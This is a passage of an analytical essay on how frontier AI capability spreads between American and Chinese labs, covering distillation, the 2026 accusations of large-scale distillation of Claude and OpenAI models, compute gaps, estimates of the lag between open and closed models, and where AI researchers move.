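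Laboratories have continued to copy from such reports. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Z.ai and other Chinese laboratories had adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a later method for reducing the cost of processing long texts. Moonshot has moved on from the designs it borrowed. Its Kimi K3 model uses two architectural changes that Moonshot had already published, one to make long inputs cheaper and one to let each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, the company said it trained K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as the model's predecessor. But it credited that gain partly to better training and data recipes, and at launch it had disclosed neither its datasets nor its training methods. A rival that copied only the architecture should therefore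 expect a smaller gain.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a team sends a stronger "teacher" model a large set of questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own "student" model to produce them. The arithmetic is the same as in ordinary training. The software adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(next token of the teacher's answer, given the question and the answer so far),

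where p is the probability the student gives to that token. In the original form of distillation, the student matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Closed services mostly supply only text, so Epoch AI considers the name inaccurate for what followers now do.

A small amount of training data can have a large effect. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to use the answer to one expensive query repeatedly.

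How much ability passes to a student model depends on its size and the subject. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with the smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
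| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scores only 4.5 points below its teacher on MATH, but 22.4 points below it on GPQA, where the smallest student does little better than the 25% expected from guessing. A benchmark close to the student's training data can therefore make the gap look much smaller than it is. Something similar may happen with frontier models. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, yet they prefer Fable for daily work, partly because developers can train for public tests.

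Even if a student model matched its teacher model perfectly, its developer would not have learned how to build the teacher. The developer would have examples of good answers but would still lack the teacher's training data, test environments and record of failures. Where the teacher fails, there are no good answers to copy. To go further, the developer needs large-scale reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI expects that followers will have to build the infrastructure for that themselves. A leading developer can also keep followers from using its best model. Anthropic reported no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public.

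Model outputs come closer to passing on the ability to build models when developers use them for AI research and engineering. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help develop reinforcement learning environments and research model architecture, and that Z.ai used it to write training tasks and judge results. A model used this way is more like a hired engineer than a source of examples, though it would presumably bring general skill and not its maker's secrets.

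### The accusations of 2026

Ordinary distillation is common, and American laboratories use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a provider's models covertly, on a large scale and against its terms.

OpenAI told US lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

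In April the White House accused China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies wrote that such campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop.

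Anthropic's September report named seven developers and gave counts for five of them. The periods differ, so daily averages are easier to compare.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
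| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter to senators, putting the number at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice.

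Some exchanges may also not have become training examples. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers. It says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, but it is unclear how many went into training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot as well. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and later found over 15,000 users sending similar ones. It wasn't sure they all belonged to one group, but believed a core of them had links to Moonshot.

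Most of this activity probably came too late to help train Kimi K3, although Business Today suggests that it may have helped. The campaign began on 1 July and intensified later in the month, but Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Any help from American models would mostly have had to come earlier, for example from the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

China's government rejects the accusations. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry says the accusations lack any actual evidence and that many American companies, which it does not name, have distilled Chinese models. Reuters reports that at a private meeting in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Alibaba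 had not responded when the state-run Global Times covered the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The expert quoted in that article called the claims an attempt to hold China back. The same expert used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused too.

The ministry also argues that Chinese models now come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This is partly right, since K3 appeared 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and its developers can hardly have pretrained it on Fable's outputs. But developers mostly add distilled examples late in training, and those examples can come from older models. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

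Outsiders can't check most of this. The companies that hold the logs compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also argues that its findings strengthen the case for limits on chip exports. Still, the accusations are specific and several companies have made them independently, so I find it hard to believe they are mostly wrong.

### How much of the gap distillation explains

Even if every figure is right, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved the resulting models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese advances depend on distillation "in significant part". Chan takes distillation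 seriously but told the House committee that it doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, because it can improve a model only so far and Chinese laboratories publish innovations that American researchers recognise as real.

The most careful estimate comes from Epoch AI, which guesses that distillation multiplies a follower's effective compute several times. One piece of evidence is that Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its method, so Epoch AI treats six as an upper limit on the saving in that case. Another is that OpenAI's "mini" models do nearly as well as the full versions on some tests, apparently with several times fewer parameters. If a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, and distillation multiplies the follower's effective compute by four, a gap of 10 / 4 = 2.5 times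 remains.

The amount of data doesn't seem to be the obstacle. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model, and MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion from Claude, by Epoch AI's estimate.

A model's pattern of weaknesses could also be evidence of distillation. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was far behind the frontier in a British test of cyber skills and also behind in mathematics, and suggests that distillation could explain both gaps. The cyber result fits that explanation, because American developers restrict their models' help with hacking, which leaves less to copy. The weakness in mathematics is harder to explain this way, because American models don't refuse to do mathematics, and it was one of the skills that passed most easily from DeepSeek-R1 to the models trained on its outputs.

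A better test would compare developers that distil with one that doesn't. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founder of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, barred his researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance used compute inefficiently in making its Doubao Pro model. This is consistent with distillation saving compute, but the evidence is only a press report and a guess.

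Anthropic's countermeasures may provide a clearer answer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cites an October update in which the company said early results showed distillers getting 90% to 99% less data. If other American developers manage the same and distillation is the main explanation, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind in 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in early November, is too early a test because Moonshot had probably collected most of its training data before the countermeasures took effect.

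### American companies on Chinese models

American companies also build on Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said its customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and Chan quotes him as calling the model fast, capable and inexpensive. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It said about a quarter of the compute in the finished model came from the Kimi base and the rest from its own training. Prime Intellect, a San Francisco start-up, built INTELLECT-3 on a version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5.

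These cases are good evidence for a limited form of the view. Cursor got a strong coding model without mastering pretraining, and nobody had to leave Moonshot. But it did need its own reinforcement learning team and a lot of compute.

It is hard to say how common such use is. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Epoch AI warns that OpenRouter is a misleading sample, since most Claude users don't go through it. China's commerce ministry points out that nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, which at least shows that those start-ups value that access.

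Methods have also moved from China to the United States. Ai2 reported training Olmo 3 with a modified version of DeepSeek's GRPO. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose so little about their training that it isn't publicly known whether they have adopted Chinese methods. They have good reason to read the Chinese labs' reports, and Epoch AI points out that publication helps leaders as well as followers. A follower narrows the gap only through what the leader doesn't already know or can't use equally well.

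### Who has tried and failed

If open weights, papers and model outputs were enough on their own, anyone with chips could match the best open-weight developers. Anyone can already match their latest model by downloading it, so the test is whether a team can build the next one.

Meta, the best-known disappointment, had far more chips than DeepSeek, years of experience with open models and access to the same literature. But Cloutier and colleagues say that its Llama 4 Maverick ended the momentum that DeepSeek-R1 had given open models, and Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning the largest Llama 4 model. This counts against the idea that chips and papers are enough. It counts less against DeepSeek's report in particular, which had been out for only about three months when Llama 4 appeared in April 2025, too late to change the main design. Meta responded by offering researchers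 the enormous sums described earlier, so its managers apparently thought the company lacked the people it needed.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did reach the frontier, but Epoch AI thinks its Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. A newcomer with enough chips can perhaps make up for weaker know-how by spending more compute.

MiniMax and Z.ai, two successful followers of the leading labs, have DeepSeek's reports, other developers' weights and, if the accusations are true, a great many of Claude's answers. Yet Epoch AI finds that both still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy a complete training recipe.

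These companies also do not work from open weights, papers and model outputs alone. *High stakes for nations in the great AI race* observes that Chinese developers publish openly but also poach each other's employees, so Z.ai may have learned some of DeepSeek's methods from new hires. Testing whether the published material and model outputs are enough would require a team with plenty of chips and nobody who had worked at a leading developer. Meta, xAI, MiniMax and Z.ai do not meet that condition, because each could hire experienced people as well as download files.

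## The view that computing power sets the pace

Some analysts think that know-how will spread whatever anyone does, and that access to chips determines who can use it. If they are right, a laboratory's lead depends on how much more compute it has than its rivals. A government that wants to keep a national lead should control chips and worry less about researchers and papers.

Cloutier and colleagues make a claim close to the first half of this view when they write that rivals reverse-engineer every major advance. Epoch AI's essay on follower companies gives the fullest argument about chips, concluding that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. It accepts that followers can make up part of a tenfold disadvantage in compute through efficiency, copying and distillation, but probably not all of it.

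Tang Jie, the chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, has also said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch AI quotes him while discussing export controls and China's weak chip production, though the quoted remark doesn't mention chips. Chan told the House committee that a shortage of compute, caused by American export controls and smaller budgets, constrains Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups. But he doesn't think compute is the only thing that matters, since those laboratories have stayed close behind the leaders without much of it.

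### Why research needs chips

Laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, not for the models they release, according to Epoch AI. A laboratory with ten times the compute can test ten times as many ideas in experiments of the same size, or the same number of ideas in experiments ten times as large.

The size of a training run matters because some methods help more as runs grow. Epoch AI gives the transformer as an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method saves 5% of the compute in a small trial and 50% in a run a thousand times larger. A laboratory that has enough compute for only the small trial may mistake the 5% for noise and drop the method. A researcher hired from a frontier laboratory could tell the team to persist, but only with methods her former employer had already tested.

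Copying a model also takes compute. Even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would need its own training run. Epoch AI assumes this takes three months, during which the leader keeps improving.

AI models now do some AI research, and a company with more chips can run more copies of its best model. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought this advantage was noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The leaders could then pull further ahead even if the ratio of their compute to their rivals' stayed the same.

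Chips also limit who can use a model after its release. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that lists 64 or more accelerator chips for running Kimi K3. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A company without enough chips may therefore have to use a much weaker model, even though it can download the best open weights.

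The effect of chips is hard to separate from that of people, because the same companies can afford both. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 for junior researchers at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. The companies with the most compute also produced the transformer, the first scaling laws and the first reasoning models, but that may be because they had the best researchers.

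### American and Chinese compute

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The amount of new capacity doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year.

Differences between companies can be larger. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Chinese technology giants have more money than these start-ups but much less than their American counterparts. Chan says Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026.

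China is trying to replace the chips it can't buy. Domestic makers supplied 41% of its AI chip market in 2025, about half of that from Huawei. Chan expects Huawei to produce 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, plans to deliver 500,000. But each chip is well behind Nvidia's best, and manufacturing is the main bottleneck. Export restrictions keep Chinese factories from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The factories instead make advanced chips on older machines, which takes more steps and produces more faulty chips.

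The national shares are only a rough guide to how much compute developers can use. Chinese companies add to their supply by renting chips abroad and obtaining smuggled ones. But very large models run best on systems that link dozens of chips tightly together, and Chinese companies have had trouble getting those. Nobody outside the American companies knows how much of their compute goes to research and how much to serving customers.

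### How far behind followers are

Estimates of the lag range from about three months to ten, partly because they measure different things.

Epoch AI has made three general estimates with its Capabilities Index (ECI). The first covers the period up to October 2025 and averages the lag of open-weight models over the range of scores they had reached. The second covers January to May 2026 and averages the lag of the best open-weight model on each day. The third compares Chinese with American models day by day, whether or not their weights were open.

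The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched two American models, GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. The assessment gives no lag in months, but GLM-5.2 was released 187 days after GPT-5.2 and 131 days after Claude Opus 4.6.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short cyber tasks and had them attack simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Mozilla's estimate, which Tom's Hardware reports, uses data from the research non-profit METR on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people.

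| Source | Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the frontier | January 2023 to October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | June 2026 | 6 months |
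| Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla | Open and closed models, by length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, cybersecurity | June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
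| Barry | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The three-month estimate is imprecise. The calculation gave 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The gap in ECI points was about 7 in this earlier estimate (interval 0 to 14) and 8 in early 2026 (interval 7 to 11), so these figures don't establish that it grew.

### Why the estimates differ

One reason is how Epoch AI defined catching up. For its four-month estimate, it recalculated the scores many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of recalculations. The same data give a lag of six months if the open model's main score has to be higher.

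The average lag also depends on which companies are counted. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was about level with the best closed model, which lowered the average lag for open-weight models but not for Chinese ones. China's longest lag, 14 months, came earlier, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024. The daily method also counts the time between a country's good models, when its existing ones fall further behind.

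The type of test can make an even larger difference. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. CAISI's results show a similar pattern in software engineering. On a public benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On a private one, in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Private tests are probably the better guide to general ability. An average can also hide one kind of task on which a model does far worse, as Nathan Lambert points out in his newsletter, Interconnects.

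In cybersecurity, the estimated lag can depend heavily on the task. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 was about level with a closed model from four months earlier. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it couldn't sustain long work. Lyptus Research estimates a lag of 5.7 months in offensive cyber skills, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios.

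It isn't clear whether the lag in cybersecurity is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so its series shows a decrease. But Barry's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. AISI had also warned that its result didn't show whether open-weight models would match the jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

None of these estimates fully accounts for unreleased models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also calculate that if Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February, that was 114 days before the release of Claude Fable 5. A 114-day delay would roughly double a four-month lag, unless followers also hold back their models.

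The amount of capability gained in a month also varies. The best ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November, a rise of more than 2 points a month. A follower that stayed four months behind would therefore have ended the year with a larger capability gap than it started with.

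### What lag a compute gap should produce

If compute sets the pace, it should be possible to predict the lag from the difference in compute. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and both increase theirs c-fold each year. Both also adopt the same new methods at the same time, which make a given amount of compute g times as productive each year. Distillation multiplies the follower's effective compute by d. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

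lag in years = log(R / d) / log(c × g).

If R = 10 and c = 2.5, a value based on the growth in new capacity, the lag is 2.5 years with no improvement in methods and no distillation (g = d = 1). If shared methods triple the productivity of compute every year (g = 3), the lag falls to 14 months. If distillation also quadruples the follower's compute (d = 4), it falls to 5.5 months.

The last figure is close to the measured lags, so a large compute gap is compatible with a short lag. But the tripling is an assumption, and the factor of four is one reading of Epoch AI's guess that distillation is worth "several times" the compute. The calculation also assumes that followers learn new methods immediately. If they learned them six months late, the lag would rise from 5.5 months to almost nine, which is longer than most of the estimates. If these numbers are right, either know-how spreads quickly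 or followers discover much of it themselves.

Under the formula, if American developers stopped distillation and the other numbers stayed the same, the lag would rise from 5.5 months to 14. If distillation continued but the ratio of compute doubled to 20, the lag would rise to about 10 months. Epoch AI expects export controls and the American building boom to keep the gap from narrowing much before 2028 or 2029. So far the lag has not clearly widened. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

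### Equal compute, unequal models

Another way to test the view is to compare models trained with similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI's data allow this for some models from 2025, though its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
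| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 4.1 | 129.8 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek | September 2025 | 3.8 | 144.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

The three Chinese models from the second half of the year support the idea that know-how spreads quickly. They came from different companies, used similar amounts of compute and scored within a point of each other.

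The American models fit the view less well. To see how much of a difference in score comes from compute, one needs to know what extra compute is worth when methods stay the same. Meta's Llama 3.1 models give a rough answer, because Meta released them together in three sizes. In Epoch AI's data, the largest took about 32 times as much compute as the smallest and scored 9.6 points higher, which is about 6.4 points for each tenfold increase. The difference between any two models is then

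difference in score = 6.4 × log₁₀(ratio of compute) + everything else,

where "everything else" includes methods, data, distillation and training for public tests.

xAI used about 100 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Alibaba did for its Qwen3 model, which came out 16 days later. By this formula, the extra compute should have been worth 13 points, but Grok 4 was only 2 points ahead. Alibaba therefore made up about 11 points in other ways. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 by 2.6 points with less than a seventh of the compute, so OpenAI's advantage in everything else was worth about 8 points. DeepSeek gained more than 5 points between January and September without using more training compute. With unchanged methods, that would have taken almost seven times as much.

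These numbers are rough. The estimated value of extra compute comes from one family of 2024 models, and between the two larger Llama models it was only about half the average. Many of the scores are also uncertain by 2 or 3 points either way. The score at a given amount of compute also reflects more than know-how. OpenAI surely knew as much as Alibaba in August 2025, yet gpt-oss-120b scored almost 6 points below Alibaba's model.

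More importantly, the data cover only training compute. Epoch AI's argument is about total compute, including experiments, but it doesn't have enough data to measure that. DeepSeek's small final runs depended on compute-intensive earlier experiments. The methods that made the Qwen3 model efficient may also have come from large experiments, at Alibaba or elsewhere. So the comparison shows that a company can get close to the frontier with a small final run, but not that it can do so with little compute overall.

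### Kimi K3 and two explanations

People who studied Kimi K3 disagreed about what to conclude from it. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* described Moonshot as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI on "far, far fewer resources". If a company with so little compute can compete with them, compute can hardly be decisive.

In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the model was six months behind, twice the lag on Raschka's index, because he thought its benchmark results overstated its ability. He also attributed much of the improvement to size. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model to date, and its preliminary ECI score was on the existing trend line for Chinese models. On this account, Moonshot improved mainly by building a bigger model and will struggle to do so again soon, as one would expect if compute sets the pace.

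The two accounts are partly compatible. Moonshot could have made its latest gains by using more compute than before, even if it still has far less than Anthropic. Chan thinks Chinese laboratories have probably stayed close through a mixture of efficient models, smuggled chips, compute rented abroad and distillation. Smuggling chips and renting compute abroad are both ways of getting more compute, so they support the view that chips matter, but they also suggest that laboratories can get around export controls.

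### Companies that had chips and still trailed

If know-how spread freely and only chips mattered, the companies with the most chips would have the best models. Several well-funded American companies have failed to build models that good.

Meta's Llama 4 Scout came out three months after DeepSeek-R1 and used about the same training compute, but scored 9.5 points lower. A shortage of chips can't easily explain that gap, much of which probably came from DeepSeek training its model to reason at length. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model, which scored 155.1 in Epoch AI's later data, a level that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 62 days earlier. Between the two releases Meta had recruited leading researchers at enormous expense. It had also had another year to add chips and learn from its mistakes, so the recovery doesn't prove that the recruits were responsible.

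Amazon is one of the four companies behind the $650 billion of planned spending, yet its Ergo model, released on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind the closed frontier. Moonshot's best model was then about three months ahead of Ergo. Amazon may have given Ergo only a small part of its compute, since it rents most of its chips to customers. Company or national totals can be a poor guide to how much compute a research team gets, which is the amount that matters.

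There is no equally clear case of a company with little compute taking the lead. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old. By then, Chinese developers were very efficient and had many of the same methods as American ones, but they were still behind.

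## How many researchers move between countries, and in which direction

Nobody publishes a count of people who have left frontier laboratories for another country. The available studies count authors at a leading AI conference, people named on one company's papers, or workers with online career profiles.

Most of these studies judge where people come from by the country of their first university degree, because nationality is rarely public. This usually works, but it counts a Chinese citizen with a bachelor's degree from California as American, even if she later returns to China.

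### Chinese researchers already in the United States

The clearest evidence on departures comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which followed the same people over time. It started with 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and did research at an American institution. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had joined Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had gone elsewhere.

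Thirteen departures in six years is a low rate, about 2.3% of the group a year. Around 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate have historically stayed long term, and this group stayed at nearly as high a rate during years of political tension. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Sheehan calls America's success at keeping such researchers "honestly quite surprising".

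The sample is only 100 people. If they were typical, the true share moving to China could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. The study also covers only people who were in the United States in 2019, so it can't show what later arrivals did or how many students decided not to come.

### Where conference authors work

NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. For Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced the education and current employer of 10,280 of those authors. Of those traced, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. For the 2022 conference, the shares were 27% in China and 46% in the United States.

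Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* gives the number of authors who took their first degree in each country, and The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives more exact shares for where they worked. Combining the two allows a fuller calculation.

| | China, 2022 | China, 2025 | United States, 2022 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from the country | 1,460 | 5,903 | 623 | 1,369 |
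| Authors working in the country | about 850 | 4,174 | about 1,460 | 3,514 |
| Difference | about −610 | −1,729 | about +840 | +2,145 |

The counts rose partly because the 2025 sample was more than three times as large. What matters is how the rows relate to each other. China kept 69% of the authors who took their first degree there:

5,903 × 0.69 ≈ 4,070.

Of the 4,174 authors who worked in China, only about 100 had a first degree from another country. About 1,830 authors with Chinese first degrees worked abroad, which left China with a net loss of 1,729. China still has the most authors, even though far more have left than have come from other countries. In the United States, by contrast, only about a third of the authors working there took their first degree there.

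The Carnegie Endowment study's net loss of 1,729 authors "in 2025" is the number who took their first degrees in China minus the number who work there now. Some of them moved decades ago, so the figure doesn't measure one year's departures. As a share of authors with Chinese first degrees, the net loss fell from about 41% to 29% in three years.

Roughly half of the increase in China's share of authors since 2022 came from keeping more of those it trained, and the rest came from training a larger share of the world's authors. If China had kept only 57% of the authors it trained, as it did in 2022, about 700 fewer of the 2025 authors would have worked there and its share would have been about 34% instead of 41%.

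Ma and Yang could trace only authors with structured online profiles, and their sample overrepresents academics relative to people from industry. According to Hindustan Times, they think this affects the trend for Europe but not those for the United States and China. That may be too confident, because frontier laboratories publish little of their best work, and researchers who stop publishing disappear from the data even if they haven't moved. The top institution was Google in 2022 and Peking University in 2025, perhaps partly because Google's researchers now publish less.

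The shares also depend on definitions. For the 2022 conference, Sheehan and Zhuang cite 42% for the United States and 28% for China, from the original version of the tracker. Their American figure is four points lower than Ma and Yang's. But the change since 2019, when the American share was 59% and the Chinese share 11%, is much larger than such differences.

### What the 30 to 1 ratio counts

The most quoted number from the Carnegie study is a 30 to 1 ratio between the United States and China, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. The summary of The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) says that for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States, one person "made the opposite journey". Readers could easily conclude that 30 researchers leave China for each one who goes there.

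The ratio divides the number of researchers with Chinese first degrees who work in the United States by the number with American first degrees who work in China, so it doesn't count moves between countries. A researcher who took her first degree in Beijing and works at OpenAI counts toward the first number. If she then joins Tencent, she counts toward neither, because her first degree isn't American. The study includes her in the 69% whom China has kept, as if she had never left.

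Even if all 1,830 authors who had left China worked in the United States, a ratio of 30 to 1 would mean that only about 60 authors with American first degrees worked in China. A few dozen more or fewer people in that group would change the ratio a great deal.

A better measure of returns is The Economist's analysis of Chinese NeurIPS authors who had earned a graduate degree abroad, which appears in The Business Times' *归国者* ("The returnees"). It found that 12% of the 2019 authors had gone back to China, compared with 28% of the 2025 authors. This is compatible with only 10 of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers moving to China, because those 100 were already at American institutions in 2019, while The Economist's 2025 group is a different set of people and includes some who went home soon after finishing their degrees.

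Combining the two datasets gives a rough idea of how many authors in China are returnees, meaning people who studied or worked abroad and then went back. If the 1,830 authors still abroad all had foreign graduate degrees and made up the 72% who had not returned, the other 28% would be about 710 people, or roughly one in six of the authors with Chinese first degrees who work in China. The true number of returnees with foreign graduate degrees is probably lower, since some of the authors abroad are still students or earned all their degrees in China.

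### The people behind DeepSeek

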